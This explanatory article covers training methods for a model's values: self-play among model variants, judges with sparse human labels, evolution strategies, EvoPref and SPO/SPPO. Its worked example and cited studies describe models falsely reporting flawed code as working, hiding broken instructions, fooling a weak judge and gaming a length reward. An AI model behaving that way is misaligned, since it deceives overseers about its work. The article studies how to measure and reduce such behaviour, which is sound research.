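# Refining an AI model's values by self-play between its variants and occasional human choices

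## What the procedure is and where it comes from

Refining an AI model's values by self-play between its variants is a training method in which the model produces several versions of its own behaviour, all the versions do the same tasks, and the chosen versions shape the next model. People make only a small share of the choices, because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and an automatic judge makes the rest. The procedure has no settled name, and no published system appears to apply all of it to a model's values. Its parts are older, and some date back to the 1980s.

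### One round

Suppose a coding model hands over a program that crashes on an empty file and reports that everything works. Its developers want it to disclose flaws in its work, so they make eight versions of it. One gets an extra instruction to list known problems, another gets slightly different weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and so on. All eight write the same hundred programs and attach a note to each on what might be wrong with it. A second model compares the notes in pairs and picks the better one, though a person picks for a few pairs instead. The developers then train the model on the winning notes, or keep the winning version and discard the others, and repeat the process.

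Each of the eight competing versions of the model is a *variant*, and together they are the *pool*. A *round* is one pass of producing, comparing, selecting and updating. The *judge* is the model that picks between outputs when no person does, and a *human label* is one person's choice between two outputs. The *check interval* is the number of rounds the judge decides alone between batches of human labels. *Self-play* is training in which a model's opponents, or the outputs it has to beat, come from copies or earlier versions of itself.

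A variant can be as small as one answer. Eight samples from the same weights on the same task make an *answer-level* pool, and selection among them picks the best note for that task. A *model-level* variant has its own instructions or weights and uses them on every task, so selection is based on its whole record. This matters for a trait like candour, because a model can admit flaws in easy programs and hide them in hard ones. A model-level comparison can reveal that pattern, while a comparison between two answers to one task can't. But it takes a lot of work, since eight variants and a hundred programs already produce 800 notes.

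"Values" here means measurable dispositions, expressed as how often a model behaves a certain way across many situations. In the example, the rate is the share of flawed programs whose flaw the model admits. The procedure does not address whether the model cares about honesty in some inner sense.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a real counterpart to the example, a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output after its main answer, reporting where it broke instructions or cut corners. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the main answer. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it then failed to confess. It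 would be the same if the model misbehaved in half of the cases and failed to confess about 9% of its violations, or misbehaved in a tenth of them and failed to confess about 44%. The result shows that a disposition to admit flaws can be measured and trained, but OpenAI trained it with a reward rather than by selecting among competing variants, so it remains open whether selection would produce it.

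Two more quantities determine how much a round can achieve. *Spread* is how much the variants in a pool differ in the value being measured. There is plenty to select from if the eight coding variants range from admitting 30% of their flaws to admitting 70%, but almost nothing if they all admit about 50%. *Agreement* is the correlation between a selector's choices and that value. It is high for a judge that reliably picks the franker note, near zero for one that picks by tidy formatting, and negative for one that favors confident notes. Every round decided by a judge with negative agreement makes the model less frank.

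### From choices to scores

A human label records only which of two outputs won, while training usually needs a number for each output. The standard link is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one output is the preferred one. If output A has score a and output B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

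Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), which is 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so scores of 5 and 4 predict the same split as scores of 1 and 0.

To build a *reward model*, developers adjust a model until its scores make the human labels they have collected as probable as possible under the formula. The model can then score outputs that nobody has read. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that human labels favour, usually through a reward model. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), a model supplies the labels, often by following written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI.

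Both methods usually penalize the trained model for moving away from a reference model. Training maximizes the score minus some multiple of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's and is zero if it hasn't changed. Suppose the original coding model discloses a certain flaw in 20% of its notes, the trained one discloses it in 80%, and nothing else changes. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83.

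The penalty is there because scores can mislead. *Overoptimization* is the point at which a rising score from a judge or reward model no longer means that people are more satisfied. OpenAI deliberately produced this by training models against a weak judge that they could fool. The weak judge's scores for the answers rose even as a stronger evaluator's scores fell. Confessions trained against the same weak judge became more accurate during training, which is encouraging for the example in this section, though the experiments were small.

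### Breeding by eye

The oldest ancestor of the procedure is interactive evolutionary computation, in which a program breeds candidate designs and a person decides which of them reproduce. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers on it and traced the field to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 bred insect-like line drawings on a computer by repeatedly picking a drawing and mutating the numbers that set its branches and angles. Later systems applied the same method to music, hearing aids and robot movements. Three professional tasters used one to blend five kinds of coffee bean until they could not tell the blend from a target coffee.

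People use this method when they can recognize a good result but cannot write a formula for it. Candour in a coding model is also something people can recognize but cannot reduce to a formula. Users tire, however, and Takagi put the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations, with pools no larger than a screen can show or a listener can remember. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) concludes that one user cannot reach most significant discoveries in a single session. One remedy is to let many users continue each other's work. Another, which *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) adopts, is to limit the search in advance to one class of images, such as faces or shoes, so that the user has less to look through.

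Other remedies anticipate the procedure quite closely. Some researchers in Takagi's survey built a function, in effect a reward model, that predicted a user's ratings. They applied it to 200 candidates and showed the user only the best ten. One group bred rules for classifying damage to stainless steel and asked a person to choose only at every 100th generation, an early case of a long check interval. The program's scores changed sharply at the 100th or 200th generation, so rare human choices were enough to move the search. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes a later version, in which a model of the designer's taste chooses in the generations between the designer's own choices, and the program updates the model after each choice the designer makes. The designer loses immediate control, and the model may fit the latest choices too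 closely or too loosely.

These stand-ins have a mixed record. Takagi reported that sorting the displayed candidates by predicted rating worked in simulation but did not measurably reduce real users' fatigue. Part of the difficulty was that people rate candidates relative to the others on display, so a rating from many generations ago may mean something different now and is noise to a predictor. Judgments about values have the same problem, since a note that looked admirably frank in round 1 may look evasive next to the notes of round 50.

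### Human comparisons for trained agents

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought this kind of choosing into modern machine learning, citing work on interactive evolution among their predecessors. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. The agent acted and learned from a reward model's predictions while people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long and the reward model learned from their comparisons. The reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusted for an assumed 10% chance that the person answers at random. This adjustment lowers the 73% in the worked example to about 71% and caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

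People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. With 5,500, they made substantial progress on most of the seven Atari games, though the Qbert agent never beat the first level. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no scoring rule existed, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Five thousand labels took about five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. The results with real people come from single runs, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, but the roughly thousandfold saving in human time does not depend on them.

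Christiano and colleagues also varied when people gave their labels. They normally asked for labels less often as training went on, at half the rate once training had run twice as long. When they instead gathered all the labels at the start, agents performed poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the table-tennis game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. The reward model had learned part of the goal from early behaviour, and the agent then began behaving in ways that no one had compared. This problem was the original reason for going back to people during training.

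### Games, where the rules pick the winner

Self-play had its great successes in board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started from random play, given only the rules of chess. It overtook Stockfish, then the world-champion program, after four hours of training, and in a 100-game match against Stockfish it won 28 games and drew the rest. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. The rules determined whether each game was a loss, a draw or a win (scored −1, 0 or +1), and the program adjusted its network to predict that result and to choose better moves.

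AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used a pure form of model-level selection. After each stretch of training, the new version played the best version so far and replaced it only if it won 55% of the games. A 55% win rate is a Bradley–Terry score difference of just 0.2. The program could build on improvements this small because the count of wins was reliable. AlphaZero dropped the test and updated one network continuously. It still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, although the two programs differed in other ways.

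In games, self-play relies on the rules to decide who won. Researchers who apply it to language models can also have variants compete, but they need another way to pick the winner when the contest is about values. A test can establish that a program crashes on an empty file, but not that the coding model's note mentions every flaw worth mentioning or puts the serious one ahead of the trivial ones. People disagree about such things and change their minds, and a model used as a judge makes errors of its own. If one variant beats another 55 times in 100, the selector preferred it more often, but that is evidence of greater honesty only if the selector tends to prefer the more honest answer.

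Some values are easier to judge reliably than others, and admitting flaws is one of the easier ones. OpenAI argues on its alignment blog that checking a fault a model has admitted is easier than finding every fault in its answer. If a false report fools the judge half the time and an honest one passes more often than that, honesty earns the higher reward on average. The argument is weaker when a model reports no faults, because the judge must still search the whole answer to confirm the report.

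The successes in games also give no reason to expect that a trait selected in one kind of task will carry over to others. AlphaZero's method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, points out. Developers who select for candour in coding notes want it to carry over to medical summaries and legal drafts that nobody compared.

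### What researchers have tested together

Two experiments from 2026 come closest to the full procedure, from opposite directions. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) bred variants of a language model with seven billion parameters, keeping a pool of 32 small sets of added weights over 50 generations. Automatic scorers rated the variants for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and no person made any of the choices. Selection that deliberately preserved variety gave adequate answers on 82.5% of 50 clusters of prompts, against 70.0% for the best conventional method tried. The two methods scored almost the same on a standard test of alignment quality, at 75.5% and 75.0%. Each variant answered 256 prompts per generation, or about 410,000 answers in total, which would take a person about 6,800 hours to read at a minute each. Guo, Wu and Yiu leave human choices during the search to future work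 and acknowledge that their scorers capture alignment imperfectly.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested answer-level variants with labels arriving throughout training. Its nine-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. In every cycle, a rater compared two answers for each of 64 prompts, and the reward model learned from those choices. For another 64 prompts, the reward model ranked the answers without labels, much as a judge fills the gaps between human choices. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the most efficient version matched conventional RLHF trained on 200,000. However, the rater was a simulation built on a larger model that had learned from real human feedback, and its choices reflected general preferences about answers rather than targeting a particular value.

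| Work | What competes | Who or what chooses | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel-damage rules in Takagi | Sets of rules | A program, with a person every 100th generation | Classifying damage |
| Christiano and colleagues | Clips of one agent's behaviour | People, with a reward model in between | Game and robot skills |
| AlphaGo Zero in Silver and colleagues | Whole versions | The rules of Go | Winning |
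| Guo and colleagues | Whole versions | Automatic scorers | Helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty |
| Asghari and colleagues | Answers from one model | Simulated raters and a reward model | General preference |

The missing experiment would have real people choose between whole versions of a language model at set intervals, have a judge choose in the rounds between, and track a value such as admitting flaws. The hardest part is how the people and the judge affect each other's choices. After a long interval, people see only the variants that the judge has kept. If the judge has removed those that admit flaws, people can't choose any until the model produces new ones.

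## Producing the variants

How developers make the variants determines how varied the pool is, which limits how far one round can move the model's values. It also determines how the next model can inherit the winner's advantages, since some differences are in the weights and others are only in a prompt or a single answer.

### Sampling several answers

The easiest variants to produce are repeated answers from one model. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and draws one at random, so eight runs on the same program yield eight different notes. Developers can make the notes differ more by raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely to be drawn.

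Sampling only brings out behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. If the coding model admits a flaw in 20% of its notes, eight samples include at least one admission with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. At a rate of 1%, the probability is 8%. All eight notes come from the same weights, so developers must train the next model on the winning notes to make similar notes more likely. Both writing the notes and training on them take compute.

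Such training can make the next pool less varied. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, measured this on mathematics problems with no person or outside judge involved. They examined TTRL, an existing method in which a model answers a problem many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and training rewards the attempts that agree with it. Among problems where the most common answer was wrong, at least one other attempt was right for 45.1% early in training and 38.3% sixty-five steps later, so a better selector could have found a correct answer for a smaller share of them.

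Their alternative, EVOL-RL, still selects by majority but also rewards novelty. Attempts that agree with the majority receive a reward between 0.5 and 1, and the others receive one between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, the reward is higher the less an attempt's reasoning resembles that of the other attempts. EVOL-RL also rewards the model for staying less certain about its next word, and it lets rare successes gain more probability in a single update. With these changes, among problems where the majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct attempt rose from 45.3% to 55.5%. In one test on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, removing the novelty reward cut the share that the model solved at least once in 16 tries from 43.2% to 27.0%.

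Majority voting is a poor way to select values, because it only reflects the model's habits. If six of eight notes hide the flaw, EVOL-RL's rule rewards every evasive note more than every frank one, and a frank note's novelty only reduces its penalty. The method could still keep the model producing some frank notes until a person or a better judge picks them. Zhou and colleagues tested it on reasoning tasks, so this use remains a conjecture.

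### Changing the instructions

Developers can target a value directly with written instructions. They can tell one variant of the coding model to list every known problem, give another the principle that no crash should surprise the user, and give a third neither instruction. These variants need at most a slightly longer prompt and no training, and anyone can see how they differ by reading the prompts. A behaviour too rare to appear in eight samples may appear in most notes once developers add an instruction for it.

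However, the difference exists only in the text. Developers can edit the winning instruction and carry it into the next round, but the model then depends on its prompt. To move the behaviour into the weights, they have to train the model on the winner's notes with the instruction removed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) did something similar with languages in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They instructed models to answer in French, German or Spanish, then trained the models on those answers. The result was close to that of training on outside translations, and blends of the two kept almost all of the behaviour.

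Gröger and colleagues also found that, across nine behaviours and 18 models, most of the effect of such training came from a single push to the model's internal state that was the same for every input. This push alone kept 86% of the gain on average. That is encouraging for developers who want candour to carry over from coding notes to medical summaries, but none of the nine behaviours concerned honesty. When the researchers trained the push by itself on traits such as a persona, a language or a format, the models' adherence averaged only 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

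### Saving checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Developers often have many already, so using them as variants requires little beyond storage. Training resumes from the winner, so the next model can keep everything the winner learned. AlphaGo Zero's newest version played its best version in this way.

Developers don't control how checkpoints differ, though. A later checkpoint of the coding model may be franker, but it is probably also a better programmer, and a selector may prefer it for its code. The gaps in skill can be large. Gröger and colleagues tested 15 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, on skills rather than values. After 9 billion tokens (word fragments) of training, a small adjustment raised the model's accuracy at classifying texts from 57% to 86%. On science questions, the adjusted model did no better than always giving the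 most frequent answer until it had been trained on 105 billion tokens. Checkpoints from the last stretch of training are likely to be closer in skill and make a fairer pool.

### Perturbing the weights

*Evolution strategies* make variants by adding a little random noise to the weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to every weight of models with billions of them. In each round their program makes 30 noisy copies. Each copy answers the training questions and always picks the most probable next word, so that only the weights can cause a difference. The program scores the copies, subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation. The new weights are then

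θ_new = θ_old + α × (1/N) × Σ Z_n ε_n

where θ stands for the weights, N for the number of copies, ε_n for the noise in copy n, Z_n for its standardized score and α for the step size. A copy that scores above average pulls the model towards its noise, and one that scores below average pushes the model away. The next model therefore inherits a blend of the whole pool. The method only runs the model and never computes gradients (the calculations that tell ordinary training which way to move each weight), which saves a lot of memory. The computer can even store each copy's noise as a single random seed.

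In the experiment closest to training a value, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for short answers. Models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols when the KL penalty was absent or weak. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did this, even though it had no KL penalty. At its better setting, the evolution strategy achieved slightly more reward than the best GRPO run that didn't produce nonsense (0.919 against 0.911), with about half the KL divergence (0.81 against 1.59). Honesty is a much harder target than length, but the result suggests that the method used to make variants can affect how easily they exploit a flawed score.

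Scoring whole copies also suits traits that no single answer reveals, such as candour across a hundred programs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to make a model's answer to a question consistent with its separate answer about whether it knows. Ordinary gradient training cannot link the two answers because it handles one example at a time.

Adding random noise to copies of a model can give them different skills. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested 500 noisy copies on seven tasks and found that copies that improved at one task tended to get worse at others, and that this tendency was stronger in larger models. They also showed that a single successor can keep most of a pool's gains. A vote among the best 50 copies raised a small model's score on school mathematics from 58.8% to 76.4%, and a single model trained on those copies'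 answers reached 74.9%.

Particular behaviours are harder to produce by chance. Gröger and colleagues made 300 noisy copies at several noise levels and searched them for improvements in nine behaviours. Some behaviours are narrow targets, meaning they appear only when the internal state is close to ideal. The search found nothing for the narrowest quarter and succeeded in 17% of cases for the widest quarter. Three behaviours turned up in none of the 18 models. It is unknown whether candour is a narrow or a wide target.

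Adding noise to every weight can also damage abilities that nobody is scoring. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained two small models on four reasoning tasks, and GRPO beat the evolution strategy in seven of the eight comparisons. One model that the evolution strategy trained on number puzzles lost about 10% of its accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense. The loss continued after the puzzle score had levelled off, which is a reason to stop training early. The model's weights had also moved about a thousand times as far as under GRPO. The low KL divergence in the brevity experiment doesn't contradict these results, because Qiu and colleagues measured it on prompts like those in training. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reviews other research that links forgetting to KL divergence from the original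 model, so developers would do well to measure it on unrelated prompts too.

In return, the next pool may stay more varied. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, compared reinforcement learning with an evolution strategy on mathematics, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On school mathematics, the evolution strategy typically caught up with reinforcement learning at two tries per problem and solved more problems when given more tries. With enough tries, some of the original models overtook their reinforcement-learning versions, but none overtook their evolution-strategy versions.

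### Breeding adapters and merging models

Developers can confine the changes to a small add-on called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 131,000, less than 1% of that. Dozens of adapters can share one copy of the model. Developers can pass a winning adapter on to the next model by copying it or adding it into the weights.

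*PopuLoRA* (2026) describes ways to make new adapters from old ones in seconds without retraining. One mutation adds noise to a random third of the adapter's parts, and another deletes some of its components so that the child has to relearn them. Crossovers combine two parents. The paper excludes operators whose children lost too much of their parents' ability. The method in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025) starts with random mixtures of expert adapters, then crosses, mutates and selects among them.

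Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *ESSA*, search a much smaller space. Ordinary fine-tuning first produces an adapter, and their program then varies only the strengths of the directions in which that adapter already changes the model, which is about 1,800 numbers for a model with seven billion parameters. The method matched or beat GRPO training of adapters, including in tests where reward models scored helpfulness and safety. With compressed weights, a variant of a 72-billion-parameter model fits on a single graphics processor. However, the search depends on the fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning examples contain no frank notes, there may be no direction towards candour to strengthen. *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (2026) reports a related limit on a synthetic task, where evolving the choice of adapter for each token helped only when the adapters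 already suited the task.

Merging combines the weights of whole models, for example by averaging them. If one version of the coding model is frank but wordy and another is terse but evasive, merging them in different proportions can produce models in between. A value that neither parent has is unlikely to appear, and merging works best when the parents descend from the same model. Merging needs no training beyond that of the parents, and the result is an ordinary model that the next round can start from. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini et al., 2025) provides software that searches for good merges on consumer hardware. Testing the candidates takes most of the compute, so the software estimates each merge's score using less.

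### EvoPref, step by step

EvoPref combines several of these techniques and applies them to traits close to values, with automatic scorers doing all the selecting. Guo and colleagues start with 32 adapters with small random weights. In each generation, the equivalent of a round, all 32 answer the same 256 prompts, so none wins by getting easier questions. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, scores harmlessness. For honesty, each adapter answers 100 fixed questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

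The program then stores the adapters in an archive, a grid of 1,000 cells with ten steps for each of the three scores. An adapter that scores 0.87 for helpfulness, 0.76 for harmlessness and 0.54 for honesty goes into cell (8, 7, 5). It stays there until another adapter in the same cell *dominates* it, meaning that the other adapter scores at least as high on all three and higher on at least one. The archive can therefore keep a very cautious adapter after the pool has shifted to adapters with different scores.

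Parents come from the pool through contests between two adapters. The program prefers adapters that no other dominates and breaks ties in favour of the one with fewer near neighbours on the three scores, which is the *crowding rule*. It makes children by adding noise to the parents. In 30% of cases it also crosses them with an archive member:

A′ = γA₁ + (1 − γ)A₂ and B′ = γB₁ + (1 − γ)B₂

with γ drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.7. The adapter's effect is the product of B′ and A′. At γ = 0.5, each parent's own product therefore counts for a quarter, and the other half pairs one parent's B with the other's A, so a child can behave in ways that neither parent did. Every ten generations the program increases the noise by 20% if more than a fifth of the children improved on their parents, and reduces it by about 5% if fewer did.

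Guo and colleagues ran EvoPref 30 times and gave it the same computing time as several methods that train by gradients on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best of those, ORPO, is the conventional method that EvoPref clearly beat on coverage of prompt clusters and nearly tied with on alignment quality. A cluster counts as covered when accuracy on it exceeds 60%. Collapse, the share of prompts on which the answers nearly all follow one template, was 20.6% for ORPO and 11.0% for EvoPref. Guo and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time (RewardBench is the test of alignment quality):

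| Version | Clusters covered | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| EvoPref, pool of 32 | 82.5% | 75.5% |
| Without the archive | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| Without the crowding rule | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| Without crossover | 79.0% | 74.7% |
| Pool of 8 | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| Pool of 64 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Random search | 68.8% | 71.3% |

Nearly all of EvoPref's advantage in coverage disappears without either of the two devices that protect variety, so breeding alone does not explain the advantage. The number of models may explain some of it, because EvoPref ends with an archive of 187 adapters on average, while ORPO ends with one model. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that also ends with one model, covered 72.5%.

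The evidence on values themselves is weaker. EvoPref beat ORPO on safety by 91.2% to 89.7%, but the classifier that graded this test was also used to select the adapters. EvoPref also won on truthfulness, by 53.3% to 51.5%, but the 817 test questions included the 100 used for selection.

The archive could still be useful when people choose only rarely. Some of its adapters scored above 0.85 on helpfulness and 0.76 on harmlessness, while others scored 0.72 on helpfulness and above 0.95 on harmlessness. After many automatic rounds, a person could choose from all of these instead of only the judge's latest picks. But an archive protects only the traits its grid measures, so a pool meant to keep frank variants needs a score for frankness.

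### Choosing a method and a pool size

The choice of method depends mostly on how often the model already shows the desired behaviour. If a fraction p of its answers do, a pool needs about ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) samples for a 95% chance of including at least one. That is 14 samples when p is 20%, 59 when it is 5% and 299 when it is 1%. Sampling is the obvious method when p is near 20%, but when it is near 1%, an instruction that asks for the behaviour takes much less compute. A trait that shows only across many tasks needs model-level variants. A sensible but untested combination would be to use instructions to bring out different degrees of candour, train one adapter on the notes from each, and then breed the adapters.

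The work grows quickly with the size of a model-level pool. With 32 variants instead of 8, the coding model's 800 notes become 3,200. EvoPref gained a lot from growing its pool from 8 to 32, but the further gain at 64 was not statistically significant. Thirty copies were also enough for Qiu and colleagues, although earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) makes very large pools practical by giving each answer in a batch its own perturbation, but each variant may then write only one answer, which is too little for a person to judge its habits. A larger pool can increase the spread among variants, and so the change that selection can produce, but it also gives a flawed judge more chances to pick a variant that only seems frank.

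### Checking for differences in style only

A pool of variants can look varied when its members differ only in wording. Gan and Isola analysed why their noisy copies scored higher than the original model on school mathematics. The copies' answers were newly marked correct on 19.0% of the questions because they fixed the format, and on 12.3% because they solved a problem that the original had got wrong. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and gave each variant a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. After the same selection and voting, these variants matched or beat noisy weights on most reasoning tasks. On a chemistry test, they scored higher partly by naming the most common type of reaction more often. Differences in score are therefore weak evidence that variants differ in anything deeper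 than output habits.

For the coding model, developers can plant known flaws in the programs and count how many each variant discloses, regardless of wording. They can also have another model rewrite all the notes in one style and length, then check whether the judge still picks the same winners. The method of Dufour and colleagues can serve as a further control. If a pool with random token preferences varies as much in disclosure as the real pool, the changes to the weights have added little.

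Chance also produces some spread. If eight identical variants each disclose about half of 100 flaws, the best and worst scores could easily differ by 14 percentage points. Testing the highest and lowest scorers again on new programs shows whether the gap is real.

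## Comparing the variants with one another on tasks

Once the variants in a pool differ substantially, they all do the same tasks and a selector compares their outputs in pairs. Eight coding variants form 28 pairs, so a hundred programming tasks allow 2,800 comparisons. The obvious way to use these comparisons is to count each variant's wins. Researchers have also analysed the contest as a game, showing when counting wins is misleading and how a single model can play both sides.

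### The preference game

Two players each enter one variant. Both variants do a randomly drawn task, and a selector, either a person or a judge, picks one of the two outputs. A player's payoff is the probability that the selector picks its variant's output. Write P(A ≻ B) for the probability that A's output wins against B's. One of the two has to win, so

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ A) = 1

and the game is *constant-sum*: whatever one player gains, the other loses. A variant that meets a copy of itself gets 1/2.

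Players may also enter a mixture, such as A for a third of the tasks and B for the rest. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of entries that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. In this game both players can use the same equilibrium entry, π*, which wins at least half the time against everything else on offer:

P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 for every available π

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) call π* the Minimax Winner, a term from voting theory, and point out that one always exists when mixtures are allowed. The game matters when no set of Bradley–Terry scores for the variants explains the choices, because if such scores exist, the equilibrium is the variant with the highest score.

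### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose three coding variants describe a flawed program in different ways. A lists every flaw, B explains the most serious one in detail, and C gives a one-line warning. The selector prefers A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 80% of the time. Each variant loses to one of the others, so none is best. Giving each variant a single score can't represent these preferences, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons gives B and C the same score and predicts that A beats B only 40% of the time, so it gets the winner of that pair wrong.

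The equilibrium is a mixture that wins half the time against each of the three variants. A's win rate against B is 10 points above 50%, B's against C is 20 points above, and C's against A is 30 points above. Call the shares a, b and c. Against A, the mixture's gain from C must equal its loss from B, so 30c = 10b. Against B, its gain from A must equal its loss from C, so 10a = 20c. Therefore b = 3c and a = 2c. The shares add up to 1, so the mixture is 1/3 A, 1/2 B and 1/6 C. As a check, its win rate against C is (1/3 × 20%) + (1/2 × 70%) + (1/6 × 50%) = 50%.

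Counting wins gives a different answer. If each pair meets equally often, B and C tie for first place with 55% of their comparisons won, while A wins 40%. But C has the smallest share of the equilibrium because it does well only against A and usually loses to B, which makes up half of the mixture.

A group can produce a circle of preferences even if each person in it is consistent. If a third of users rank the notes A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. But consistent people could not produce the example's figures of 60, 70 and 80 percent. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the circle, so the percentages could total at most 200, and these total 210. Some of the choices must come from selectors who contradict themselves, perhaps by looking for thoroughness in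 one pair and brevity in the next. Swamy and colleagues cite psychological research from 1969 that found such inconsistency in individuals.

Chance can also produce circles. If three variants are equally good and a coin flip decides each pair, a circle appears a quarter of the time. With 100 tasks, a 60% win rate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A circle therefore needs retesting on new tasks, just as a gap in scores does.

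A mixture is reasonable for matters of taste, such as how long a note should be. Swamy and colleagues argue that it also avoids leaving a large group dissatisfied every time. But it doesn't always protect minorities. With two variants and a 51% majority, the equilibrium is entirely the majority's choice. A mixture is a poor outcome for honesty, because if one variant in the circle hides flaws, a fixed share of the notes will omit them. Such a circle suggests that "which note is better?" combines several questions, and developers would do better to ask about candour separately.

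### Win rates as rewards

Developers could look for the equilibrium by training two models against each other, but this takes extra memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues proved that one model is enough, because two copies that start out the same and learn by the same rule face the same situation in every round and so never diverge.

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) samples several outputs from the current model, and a person or a judge compares them in pairs. Each output's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so an output that beats five of seven others gets 5/7, or about 0.71. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs with high rewards more likely, and the next round samples from the updated model. SPO needs no reward model. Its rewards are relative to the current pool, so an output that earned 0.71 in round 1 may earn only 0.5 in round 10, when most of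 the others are as good.

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, using programmed rules instead of people to supply the preferences. When preferences among three options were circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A), SPO learned the equilibrium mixture almost exactly, while training on a reward model typically ended with a single option. In another test, the robots had to earn as much as possible while keeping their earnings in the last quarter of each episode below a limit. SPO, which compared whole episodes, learned to do this consistently, while a reward model that scored each moment separately often failed. Honesty can also depend on a whole episode, since whether a model's final report is honest depends on what the model did earlier.

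SPO was less reliable when the researchers reversed some of the choices at random. It matched the reward model on some tasks but did noticeably worse on others, because a reward model averages out mistakes in individual choices. Human labels contain many such mistakes, so training on them without a reward model can give worse results.

### Multiplicative weights

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, independently developed a method for language models, known as SPPO. It rests on an older rule for solving games, the multiplicative-weights update:

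π_new(y) = π_old(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π_old)) / Z

Here π_old(y) is the probability that the current model gives answer y, P(y ≻ π_old) is that answer's win rate against the model's own answers, η is the step size, and Z rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

In the circular example, with η = 1 in the update rule, the model starts by writing notes like A's, B's and C's equally often. If a meeting between two notes of the same kind counts as half a win, A wins 43% of the time and B and C each win 53%. After one update, A's share falls from 33% to about 31%, and B's and C's rise to about 34%. In the next round B gains more than C, because A, which beats B and loses to C, has become rarer. The shares keep moving around the equilibrium. With small enough steps, their average over many rounds approaches 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and Wu and colleagues prove that the remaining gap shrinks in proportion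 to 1/√T after T rounds. Developers usually keep the latest or best model, not the average, so the guarantee does not strictly cover what they use.

A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to update them all, so SPPO works from samples. For each prompt, the model writes five answers. PairRM, a small judge trained on human preferences, compares them with one another, and the program estimates their win rates. Training on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers then tries to satisfy

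log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) = η × (win rate of y − 1/2)

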